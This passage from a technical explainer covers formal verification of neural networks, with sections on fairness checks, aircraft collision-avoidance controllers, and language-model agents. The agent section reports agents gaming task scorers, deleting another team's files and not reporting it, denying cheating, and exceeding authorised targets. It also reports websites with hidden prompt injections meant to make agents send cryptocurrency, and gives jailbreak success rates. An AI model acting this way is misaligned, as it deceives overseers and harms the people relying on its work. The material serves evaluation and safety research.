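for all n, p, p′: decision(p, n) = decision(p′, n).

A developer can test this for a single applicant by changing the attribute and running the model again. A verifier has to analyze two runs of the model together to prove it for every possible applicant, as with the other hypersafety properties discussed earlier.

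In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) build one larger network from two copies of the model. It takes two sets of protected attributes, p and p′, and one set of other attributes, n. It sends p and n to the first copy and p′ and n to the second, and outputs 1 if their decisions differ. The original model is individually fair exactly when no valid input makes the larger network output 1. The check is limited to valid inputs because the verifier might otherwise return a person with 2.5 children or two marital statuses.

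Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, give a small example:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

The protected attribute x₁ lies between 0 and 8, and x₂ lies between −1 and 1. We read y ≥ 0 as approval. For the applicant (4, 0), both units equal 4, so y = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the network approves. For (8, 0), both units equal 8, so y = 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the network refuses. The two applicants differ only in x₁, so the pair is a counterexample.

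The network is unfair at every value of x₂, not just at 0. If x₁ is 0, only one unit is active and y = 1 − 0.6|x₂|, which is at least 0.4, so the network approves everyone. If x₁ is 8, both units are active and y is −0.6 whatever x₂ is, so the network refuses everyone.

A verifier can find such pairs using the methods described earlier, but this is harder than checking local robustness. Two copies of the network have twice as many ReLUs, which can square the number of cases. The property must also hold for all possible people, not just those near one example. However, Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that solvers for integer programs have become thousands to millions of times faster since the early 2000s.

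### Tools that search for unfair pairs

Fairify, a tool that Biswas and Rajan published in 2023, uses a constraint solver to search for an unfair pair across two copies of the network. To keep the search manageable, it divides the possible applicants into smaller sets and simplifies the network for each.

Huang and colleagues use concolic testing, which combines concrete and symbolic execution. Their program runs the network on a real person's data and records the conditions that determine its path, such as which ReLUs are active. It then uses a solver to find a different value of the protected attribute that breaks one of these conditions, runs the network on the result, and repeats until the decision changes.

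They tested 25 small networks that predict income, creditworthiness or the response to a bank's marketing. Their concolic search found unfair pairs in 23 networks, and Fairify found them in 19, including one where the concolic search had failed. The two methods together therefore found unfair pairs in 24 of the 25 networks. In five of these 24, about 10,000 random tests had found no unfair decision. The comparison between the two methods isn't quite even, because Fairify had a limit of 30 minutes per network, while the concolic search sometimes ran for hours.

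Huang and colleagues then used the two-copy version of their tool, PyFair, on versions of a network that developers had retrained to reduce bias. In random tests, retraining had cut the rate of unfair decisions from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%, depending on the method. PyFair still found an unfair pair in every retrained version.

Proving that a model has no unfair pairs is much harder than finding one. Huang and colleagues set every weight on the applicant's age to zero in five networks, which guaranteed that they were fair. PyFair still completed the proof for only two of the five within 30 minutes.

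A single unfair pair shows that a model is unfair, but not how unfair it is. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) measure this by counting how many clearly different scores one person could receive if only the protected attributes changed. In the example above, the nine whole-number values of x₁ from 0 to 8 give nine different outputs when x₂ is 0. Their tool, HyFair, first uses an integer-programming solver to find an unfair pair, then searches randomly near that pair for the person who could receive the most distinct scores.

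For one income network, Akash and colleagues considered 90 combinations of protected attributes. HyFair found people whose scores fell into as many as 19 separate groups across these combinations. Only about four of the 2,245 counterexamples were like this, but a developer could fix these first. Akash and colleagues used the counterexamples to retrain the network and restrict its behaviour, which reduced the number of counterexamples to about 770. The solver can prove that no unfair pair exists, but HyFair found the 19 groups by random search, so the worst case may be higher.

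### Bounds on group measures

Group measures are averages over a population, so a proof about them needs a description of that population. A verifier can then divide the possible applicants into boxes and try to prove that the model makes the same decision for everyone in a box. Suppose it proves approval for boxes that contain 40% of women and refusal for boxes that contain 50%, and can't prove either for the rest. The approval rate for women is then between 40% and 50%. If the same method gives 52% to 58% for men, the gap is between 2 and 18 percentage points. Splitting the undecided boxes can narrow this range. The method's weakness is that the population described may not match the people who actually apply.

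Sampling doesn't require a written description. If a model approves 500 of 1,000 randomly chosen men and 440 of 1,000 women, the gap is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.4. With 10,000 people in each group and the same approval rates, the interval would shrink to about 4.6 to 7.4. Measuring error rates requires larger samples, because a false-positive rate can be measured only on people who would have repaid, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have done so.

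Other methods combine the two approaches. Ma and colleagues cite one that fits a Markov chain, a simple model of random steps, to the network's behaviour and verifies group fairness on the chain with a probabilistic guarantee. They also cite Shifty, a training method whose high-confidence guarantees account for changes in the mix of groups.

### Repairing a network with a proof

Once a verifier has found an unfair pair, the developer can add it to the training data, but the retrained network may still be unfair to other people. Ma and colleagues instead change the network so that it is provably fair around chosen people. Their tool, ProF, works in two stages:

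1. For each chosen person, calculate bounds on the values entering the last layer, over every allowed value of the protected attributes. Then use gradient descent to adjust the earlier layers so that these ranges shrink, while keeping the network accurate on a small set of training examples.
2. Find the smallest change to the last layer that makes the decision the same over each person's whole range. The solver may choose either approval or refusal for each person.

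In the small example, interval bounds allow h₁ and h₂ to reach 14 at the same time. To keep y at or above 0, ProF would have to reduce both weights from 0.1 to 1/28, or about 0.036. But h₁ + h₂ never actually exceeds 16, so weights of 0.0625 would be small enough. Linear bounds limit the sum to 19.6 and allow weights of about 0.051. With tighter bounds, ProF can therefore change the weights less and preserve more of what the network has learned.

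The second stage is difficult mathematically because the unknown weights multiply the unknown values of the units. ProF removes these products using duality, a theorem that turns the search for the lowest output into an equivalent problem in which the weights appear only in linear terms. The result is an integer program with one yes-or-no variable per person, however large the network is.

Ma and colleagues tested ProF on networks for four standard datasets, including COMPAS, and repaired each network around 100 people from the training data. The table gives averages over nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. GRFT is the best of the three other methods they tested, none of which gives a proof.

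| People treated unfairly | Before repair | GRFT | ProF | Evidence for ProF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 people used for the repair | 9.22% | 2.78% | 0% | Proof |
| Everyone in the dataset | 10.56% | 3.02% | 0.43% | Measurement |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 1.31% | 0.33% | Measurement |

Ma and colleagues describe the last two rows as improvements of 95.93% and 93.16%. These are large improvements, but the proof covers only the 100 people and the variations of them that differ in protected attributes. In a further test, four search programs found 84% to 95% fewer unfair pairs on average in the repaired networks than before the repair. But in the income network repaired for race, one program still found 74% as many as before.

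The repair took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points. Vidal and Ferry note that many models often have nearly the same accuracy, so a developer may be able to choose a fairer one without losing much accuracy.

A repaired network is consistent, but its decisions may still be wrong. In the small example, the repair makes the network approve everyone in the stated range, but a network that refused everyone would be just as fair by this definition.

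### When a model passes by using proxies

The most serious objection to individual fairness is that a model can satisfy it by ignoring the protected attribute and relying on proxies. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of a city, and a bank's model approves everyone in the north and no one else. Changing an applicant's group while keeping the address fixed never changes the decision, so a verifier will prove the model individually fair, even though the model approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The networks that Huang and colleagues made fair by setting weights to zero could have the same problem.

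One reply is to define fairness in terms of causes. The developer draws a diagram of how a protected attribute could affect the decision, decides which routes are acceptable, and requires that the attribute have no effect through the others. Keita and colleagues cite PopResume, a 2026 study that separates differences due to qualifications from differences due to demographic proxies. In the bank example, an effect through income might be acceptable and an effect through address might not. But people can reasonably disagree, since income may reflect past discrimination. Data alone also usually can't show that the diagram is correct.

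The bank could also change the definition of similar people, counting two applicants as similar if their incomes and repayment records match, wherever they live. The two copies would then have different addresses as well as different groups, and the verifier would find a counterexample. However, the model could no longer use addresses to help predict the risk of default. If the developer treats every possible proxy this way, the model may have little information left to use.

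The developer can also allow small differences in ordinary inputs. For instance, Ma and colleagues count people as similar if their weekly working hours differ by at most one. If this rule applied to everyone, working hours could never affect a decision, for the same reason that no useful classifier can be locally robust around every input. ProF avoids this problem by applying the rule only around the selected people. In 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed a less strict version, which limits how much the model's outputs may differ in proportion to how different the people are.

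The simplest response is to check both kinds of fairness. The bank's model passes the individual check, but comparing approval rates reveals a gap of 60 percentage points. Some language models in the hiring study had almost no average gap between Black and White names, but comparing individual pairs showed that names still changed their decisions. Developers also need to choose carefully which outcome they measure errors against, because the hospital's risk score could have looked fair if its error rates had been calculated from the cost of care.

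## Checking a model that controls a machine

When a model controls a machine, its output affects its next input. If the model steers a car slightly too far left, the next camera picture is taken from further left. Engineers call the model and the machine together a closed loop.

Errors can build up in a closed loop. Suppose a machine, such as a pole balanced on a cart, enlarges any uncorrected deviation by 10% at every step. A deviation of 1 millimetre then grows to 117 millimetres in 50 steps. The growing deviation may also take the machine into states that were rare in the training data, where the model's next command is likely to be worse. A proof that the machine is safe has to cover the machine's motion as well as the model's individual outputs.

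### What the ACAS Xu networks compute

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. According to *Reluplex* (2017), the original design used a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, totaling under 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. These networks have been a benchmark for verifiers ever since.

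Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five commands, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The commands are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left and right turns of 1.5 degrees a second, and strong left and right turns of 3 degrees a second. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous command and the time until the aircraft are at the same height.

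The Reluplex paper defines ten properties, some for a single network and others for nearly all 45. One requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Another requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away. Of 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and timed out on five. The paper treats 35 of the counterexamples as acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous command. The other revealed a real disagreement with the lookup table, which the paper describes plans to fix by retraining.

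The completed runs took about ten days of computing in total. The leading tools now solve all of the competition's problems on these networks in at most six hours. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) gives MATLAB users one of these proofs as a ready-made example.

### Why these properties still allow collisions

One property requires that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. *Reluplex* proved it for all 42 networks tested. The formal version covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with one aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time, so no turn can prevent a near mid-air collision, which means passing within 500 feet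 horizontally. The property covers only about one forty-millionth of the networks' input space and doesn't constrain the commands given before that point.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that obeys every command immediately. Real flights are less predictable, but a safe system should at least pass under these conditions.

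Bak and Tran's method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks have a finite number of inputs and the program can run them on each one. The program works backwards from near collisions. It divides all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups and calculates where the aircraft in each group could have been one second earlier. It keeps only the positions in which a network would have given the command that leads to the near collision, then repeats the calculation from those positions. If it gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters without the rounding and usually found a real failure within a minute.

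In one case the aircraft was flying at 114 feet per second and an intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100. If the aircraft had kept flying straight, the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet away. Instead the networks steered the aircraft through a long right turn back into the intruder's path, and the two came within 254 feet of each other.

In another case, the networks output a weak right turn as soon as the intruder came into range, and the aircraft still came within about 310 feet of each other. Under Bak and Tran's equations of motion, a strong turn in either direction, begun at the same moment and held, would have kept the aircraft at least about 4,000 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range so that it can turn earlier, but in this case a strong turn at the existing range would have been enough.

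A third collision followed a sudden switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The switch came when the intruder crossed directly behind the aircraft, where a small movement makes the network's input for the intruder's direction jump from −180 to 180 degrees.

These networks were an early prototype, and intruders rarely fly at close to the speed of sound, but such speeds are within the range that the networks were trained for. Testing would also have missed many of the failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. The batches averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same height, but 0.07 when the aircraft were at different heights and converging, so in the second case most batches had none.

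With the aircraft's own speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the program proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes. The proof does not cover the original networks, but a developer could add the same rounding step to the deployed system.

### Reachability analysis

Most tools work forwards instead. They calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the machine can get into from a given set of starting states:

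1. Take the set of possible starting states.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give for those states, using the methods for single networks.
3. Use the machine's equations to calculate a set that contains every state it can reach before the next command.
4. If this set avoids the forbidden region, use it as the new starting set and go back to step 2.
5. If it touches the forbidden region, tighten the bounds or look for a real run that ends there.
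6. Stop when the required time has passed.

Suppose a machine's state is a single number x, and each step changes it to x′ = 0.9x + 0.1u, where u is the command from the network u = −ReLU(2.5x − 1.5). The state starts between 0.8 and 1 and must not fall below 0.5 in the first two steps. For these starting states, the verifier proves that u lies between −1 and −0.5. After one step, x′ is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62 and at most 0.9 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.85.

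For x between 0.62 and 0.85, u lies between −0.625 and −0.05. After the second step, x is therefore between 0.4955 and 0.76. This range includes forbidden values, so the analysis is inconclusive.

The machine is safe. The bound of 0.62 combines x = 0.8 with u = −1, but the network outputs −1 only when x is 1. Throughout this range u equals 1.5 − 2.5x, so x′ is exactly 0.65x + 0.15, and after two steps x lies between 0.5855 and 0.67. The real range shrinks by 35% at each step, while the calculated range grows by 15%. Wider ranges also loosen the bounds on the network.

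Tools can limit this growth by keeping the formula that links u to x, as linear bounds do within a network, and substituting it into the machine's equations. They can also split the starting set. If the verifier treats 0.8–0.9 and 0.9–1 separately, even the simple ranges show that x stays above 0.54 after two steps, which proves the property. As with single networks, splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many variables.

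Real machines keep moving between commands, so tools also need to bound that motion, and the equations that describe it are often nonlinear. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to controllers, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the machine. A Taylor model describes the motion by a polynomial plus a bounded error. The tool CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, shapes that can have curved sides.

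### What the tools can prove

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's comparison of four closed-loop tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The tools were run on 12 benchmarks, though not every tool was run on all 12.

| Benchmark | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cruise control keeps a safe distance | All four tools proved it |
| Rotating weight steadies a cart | Three tools proved it for all three controllers |
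| Car-like vehicle reaches a goal | Three tools proved it |
| Single pendulum | Three tools proved it; immrax refuted a different version |
| Double pendulum | Two tools proved one controller safe; three refuted the other |
| Airplane stays within limits | Three tools refuted it |
| Spinning body avoids a forbidden state | Three tools proved it |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | Two tools proved it |
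| Robot avoids an obstacle | Two tools proved it for both controllers |
| Aircraft avoids another by climbing or descending | Proofs for slower initial descents, violations for faster ones |
| Pole balanced on a cart | One proof, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | No tool solved it |

The aircraft result depends on the simplifying assumption that the pilot picks accelerations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the middle one. The specification actually lets the pilot choose among several accelerations each second.

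The tools performed very differently on some problems. CORA proved the quadrotor property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took nearly an hour, and JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. How a controller is trained can matter as much as the choice of tool. For the robot, CORA took 412 seconds with an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds with one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

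In the pole-on-a-cart problem, the controller issues a new command every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so the analysis must repeat its calculation 500 times. If the bounds widened by 1% each time, they would end up about 145 times too wide. CORA's proof covers 40% of the starting range in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3% of the original volume.

The docking spacecraft behaved well in simulations, but the set CORA calculated grew excessively. Sasaki and colleagues blame this failure on the curved condition that limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target.

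The verdicts barely changed from 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster on several problems. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. Closed-loop proofs are much less advanced than proofs about single networks.

### Proofs with no time limit

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed period, such as the next five seconds. A developer can sometimes prove safety for all time by finding a function of the machine's state that meets certain conditions at every step.

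A barrier function B separates safe states from unsafe ones. It must satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every forbidden state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 after the next step.

Together, these conditions mean that the machine can never reach a forbidden state, because B would have to become positive on the way.

A Lyapunov function V shows that the machine settles at a goal. V must be 0 at the goal, positive everywhere else, and decrease at every step until the machine reaches the goal. If these conditions hold only in some region, the proof covers only the starting states from which the decrease in V keeps the machine inside that region.

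In the one-number example, V(x) = |x| works with 0 as the goal. If x is below 0.6, the network outputs 0 and x′ is 0.9x. If x is 0.6 or more, x′ is 0.65x + 0.15, which is positive and at most 0.9x. In both cases |x| falls by at least 10% per step, so x approaches 0 from any starting point. B(x) = |x| − 1 is a barrier function for the same machine, so x never leaves the range from −1 to 1 if it starts there.

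Each condition concerns a single step, so errors in the bounds do not build up over time. The developer can join the controller, the machine's equations and V into one network and give it to an ordinary verifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes two benchmarks of this kind. One requires a proof that a simplified quadrotor is stable. The other covers nine control tasks and checks that a safety function marks no forbidden state as safe and that the machine never leaves the states marked safe.

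The main difficulty is finding a suitable function. Developers often train a second network to serve as V or B, use a verifier to look for states that break the conditions, and train again on those states. If they can't find a function this way, the machine may still be safe. The conditions must also hold over a whole region and not just near recorded examples, which becomes hard when the state has many dimensions. The states in the nine control tasks have only two to six dimensions.

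### Handing control to a simpler system

Another option is to leave the network unverified and add a runtime guard that checks each command before the machine carries it out. If the command could take the machine outside a set of safe states, the guard switches to a simple backup controller that engineers have proved can keep the machine inside that set.

Suppose x must stay between −1 and 1 in the example, and the backup always gives u = 0. Then x′ is 0.9x, so the backup is safe from every state in the range. If x is 0.95 and the network outputs 1, x′ would be 0.955, so the guard allows it. If the network outputs 2, x′ would be 1.055, so the guard uses the backup. The guard keeps x in the range however large or badly trained the network is.

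The guard has to switch to the backup while the backup can still help. If two fast aircraft were head-on and 1,800 feet apart, switching would be far too late. But if the safe set is very cautious, the backup will take over so often that the network adds little. A guard can also cause accidents. ACAS Xu is itself a safety system, and in the case of the intruder from behind, it turned a harmless encounter into a near collision. The switching rule therefore needs a closed-loop proof too.

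### When the machine or the camera differs from the model

All these proofs rely on equations that describe the machine, and those equations may be wrong. In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved that the single pendulum meets its specification when the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds. In Immrax's analysis, the controller reacted continuously, and with that one change the pendulum failed. *ACAS Xu Benchmarks* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) provides two models for testing the collision-avoidance networks, an idealised aircraft that turns perfectly and a simulated F-16. A proof for the idealised aircraft doesn't carry over to the F-16.

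Developers can allow for some of this uncertainty by replacing exact numbers with ranges. If the 0.9 in the example might be anything from 0.88 to 0.92, the first step gives x′ between 0.604 and 0.87 instead of between 0.62 and 0.85. The proof then covers every machine in that range, but the wider sets make the proof harder to complete. Developers should also compare the calculated sets with recordings of the real machine. If a single correctly measured state falls outside its set, the model is wrong.

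Camera input is harder because it has no simple specification. In the taxiing benchmark described earlier, where an image generator replaces the camera, the verifier has to prove that the combined output of the generator and controller stays within a fixed margin of a set of linear formulas. A closed-loop tool can then analyse the formulas instead of the networks.

The developer can also assume a limit on the perception error. If the camera system's estimate of x is never off by more than 0.05, the network in the example can output anything from −1.125 to −0.375 on the first step, and x′ lies between 0.607 and 0.863. The closed-loop proof can continue from that range, but only tests can support the assumed limit. If the error exceeds 0.05 in one frame out of 1,000 and the camera takes ten frames a second, the assumption fails about once every 100 seconds.

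## Checking language models and agents

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, such as a browser or a payment system, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Agents therefore work in a closed loop, like the controllers in the previous section, but no one has equations for the web pages, files and people they deal with. Developers mostly test these models and restrict what they can do.

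### How current models fail

Besides the hiring biases described earlier, developers have to deal with at least four kinds of failure. The table gives rates from late 2026.

| Failure | Lower rates | Higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing instead of declining to answer | Gemini 4 Argon 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon 11% | Claude Opus 5.5 50%, GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, GPT-6.2 Astra 59% |
| Cheating on a task | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% | Claude Opus 5 14.1%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
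| Helping with chemical weapons, per attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4%, GPT-6.2 Sol 2.3% | Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% |
| Helping with biological weapons, per attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9%, GPT-6.2 Sol 3.3% | Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% |

The guessing rates come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Each rate is how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. The two OpenAI figures are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other three are from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

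A model can be highly accurate and still guess too often when it doesn't have the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test. Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, guesses wrong on 59% of the rest and declines the others. It gives 236 wrong answers, which is 28% of all its answers. A model that answers only 400 correctly but guesses wrong on 11% of the rest gives 66 wrong answers, or 14%. The firm's overall index gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding wrong guesses (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a high rank doesn't mean that a model declines when it should.

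An agent cheats if it satisfies the program that scores a task without doing the task properly, or if it crosses a boundary to finish. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures cheating in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

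*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. AISI used another language model to look for cheating in the records of each model's reasoning and actions. This monitor may miss some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

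The table's last two rows concern harmful requests. Gray Swan's testers try to get past a model's safeguards and record how often a single attempt succeeds.

The fourth kind of failure, indirect prompt injection, happens when an agent follows instructions that someone else has put in a document or web page it reads. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's tests, although they cheat more than OpenAI's. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in 94.3% of cases, apparently with up to 15 attempts each. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 17% per attempt would produce that figure.

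### Why the proofs for image networks don't carry over

A robustness proof for an image classifier covers every image within a small distance ε of a known one. A pixel can change by 1/255 without anyone noticing. Text has no equivalent of ε because words can't change by such small amounts. Even changing one letter, such as turning "not" into "now", can reverse an instruction.

The developer could instead list the replacements that should make no difference. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five synonyms, there are 6²⁰ versions of the sentence, or about 3.7 million billion. Testing them all at a thousand a second would take more than 100,000 years. Bound propagation can cover them all at once. For each word, it draws a box around the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the word and its synonyms. But most points in the box correspond to no word, and the bounds must cover those points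 too.

The postcondition is a bigger problem, because no formula defines "harmful". *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the example of a request to show how people break the encryption that banks use. Someone might ask this out of interest in history, for an academic discussion or to get help with an attack. A second model can judge whether an answer is harmful, but a proof would then show only that two learned models agree, as with the stop-sign detector discussed earlier.

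Current language models are far larger than the networks that exact verifiers can handle. They also run once for every token they write, and each token becomes part of the next input. If two tokens are plausible at each of 1,000 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers.

Agents act on language models' answers, often for hundreds of steps. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious error at each step and the errors are independent, it has a 39% chance of making at least one in 500 steps.

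### What verifiers can prove about text

The competition includes a text benchmark, safeNLP. Its networks sort sentences into two categories, such as questions that ask whether the user is talking to a machine and those that do not. A separate, much larger model first turns each sentence into numbers. The network the verifier checks has only 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters, small enough for exact methods. Kaulen and colleagues list α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, CORA and nnenum among the tools that attempted the benchmark in 2025.

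The proofs cover boxes of vectors, and nearby vectors don't always come from sentences with the same meaning. Suppose the larger model produces just two numbers per sentence:

- "Are you a robot?" becomes (0.40, 0.10).
- "Am I talking to a machine?" becomes (0.55, 0.12).
- "Do you own a robot?" becomes (0.43, 0.08).

The second sentence is a paraphrase of the first, and the third is an unrelated question. With ε = 0.05, the box around the first sentence contains the third but not the second, and with ε = 0.15 it contains both. No value of ε gives a box that contains the paraphrase but not the unrelated question.

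The developer could instead collect many paraphrases and use the smallest box that contains them all. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, a new paraphrase has a 19/21 chance of falling within the range of 20 collected ones on any single input. If the 30 inputs vary independently, its chance of falling inside the whole box is (19/21)³⁰, or about 5%. With 1,000 paraphrases, that chance would be 94%. But the larger box is also more likely to contain sentences from the other category, and a proof would then guarantee the wrong answer for them.

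A developer who uses such a proof should therefore test how many unseen paraphrases fall inside the box and whether any sentences with a different meaning do. Even then, the proof does not cover the larger model, which might map an unusual wording to a vector far outside the box.

### Sampling from a stated set of prompts

Sampling works for a model of any size. The developer defines a distribution of prompts, for example by choosing at random one of 200 requests, one of 50 ways to phrase it and one of 10 languages. If the model fails on 10 of 1,000 prompts drawn this way, the binomial method described earlier gives 95% confidence that the failure rate over the whole distribution is at most about 1.7%. A model's answers are often partly random, but the bound still holds if each trial uses a fresh answer generated with the settings used in deployment.

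A person or another model still has to judge which answers count as failures. If that judge misses a fifth of the failures, the bound rises to about 2.1%.

In Gray Swan's cheating test, which runs each variant of its scenarios five times, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a wide confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. Repeating the same scenarios more often would not narrow the interval much, because it would provide no information about other scenarios. Even if an agent never cheated in 25 independently chosen scenarios, the developer could be 95% confident only that it would cheat in at most 11% of such scenarios. The test's scenarios also aren't a random sample of the work an agent will do, because researchers write them by hand.

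Test results can depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, as two tests of GPT-6 Astra show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. However, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI used language models to simulate the whole test environment and turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Both results can be correct, because each applies only to its own scenarios and settings.

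An attacker does not draw prompts from the developer's distribution. Even if each attempt were only average, with a 2.9% chance of success (the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra and biological weapons), 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker can learn from each refusal.

An attacker's skill also matters. In November 2026, 4,508 people tried to get past models' safeguards in a contest held by Gray Swan, and 2.8% of their 5.7 million attempts succeeded. About three quarters of the participants never succeeded, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 successes each. The overall rate is therefore a poor measure of what a skilled attacker could do. Gray Swan (2025) reported a similar rate for an earlier contest aimed at agents, with 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts. Vassilev cites research from the same year in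 which attacks on agents had a nearly perfect success rate, which is compatible with a low rate per attempt if attackers try many times.

The number of successful attacks is also a poor measure of how thoroughly testers have explored the problem. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times.

### Vassilev's theorem about guardrails

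In May 2026, the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published a theorem by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about guardrails, the rules and filters that determine which requests an AI system will answer. According to NIST, the theorem shows that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

Vassilev assumes that a policy bans infinitely many prompts, since adding harmless text to a banned prompt gives a longer one that should also be banned. The guardrails are a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

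1. Choose a number n. For a banned prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many banned prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could accept a proof of the statement for some prompt. A search program could then go through all banned prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
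4. This search program is short, because it needs only some fixed instructions and the number n. If n is a million, writing it down takes 20 bits. With 10,000 bits of instructions, a program of 10,020 bits would output a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never accept such a proof, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

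Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow, because the unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not harm. A filter can block a prompt even if the shortest program that outputs it is unknown. The search program in step 3 must also be able to identify banned prompts, and a guardrail with that ability could block them.

There are also finite sets of guardrails that no prompt can get past. For example, a system could answer only 500 approved questions, matched letter for letter, and refuse everything else. It would be robust but of little use as an assistant. The more important claim is that no one knows how to stop every harmful request while still allowing open conversation, and the attack results support that claim better than the theorem does.

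Vassilev gives a second version of the proof for real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. A limit of a million tokens allows prompts of about 32 million bits, so the search program can still be much shorter than some prompts. But if the input is a form field of 30 characters, or 240 bits, the search program would almost certainly be longer than any prompt, and the proof would no longer reach a contradiction. A system whose only input is four menus of ten options has 10,000 possible inputs, so a developer can test them all if the same input always gives the same answer.

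The theorem also does not rule out proofs of narrow properties. It shows that some true statements have no proof, but a developer may need to prove only that a program never sends money without approval.

NIST advises continually searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This is sensible, but updates don't always help. Zorz reports that training agents on more prompt-injection attacks left them easier to hijack.

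### Proofs for the code a model writes

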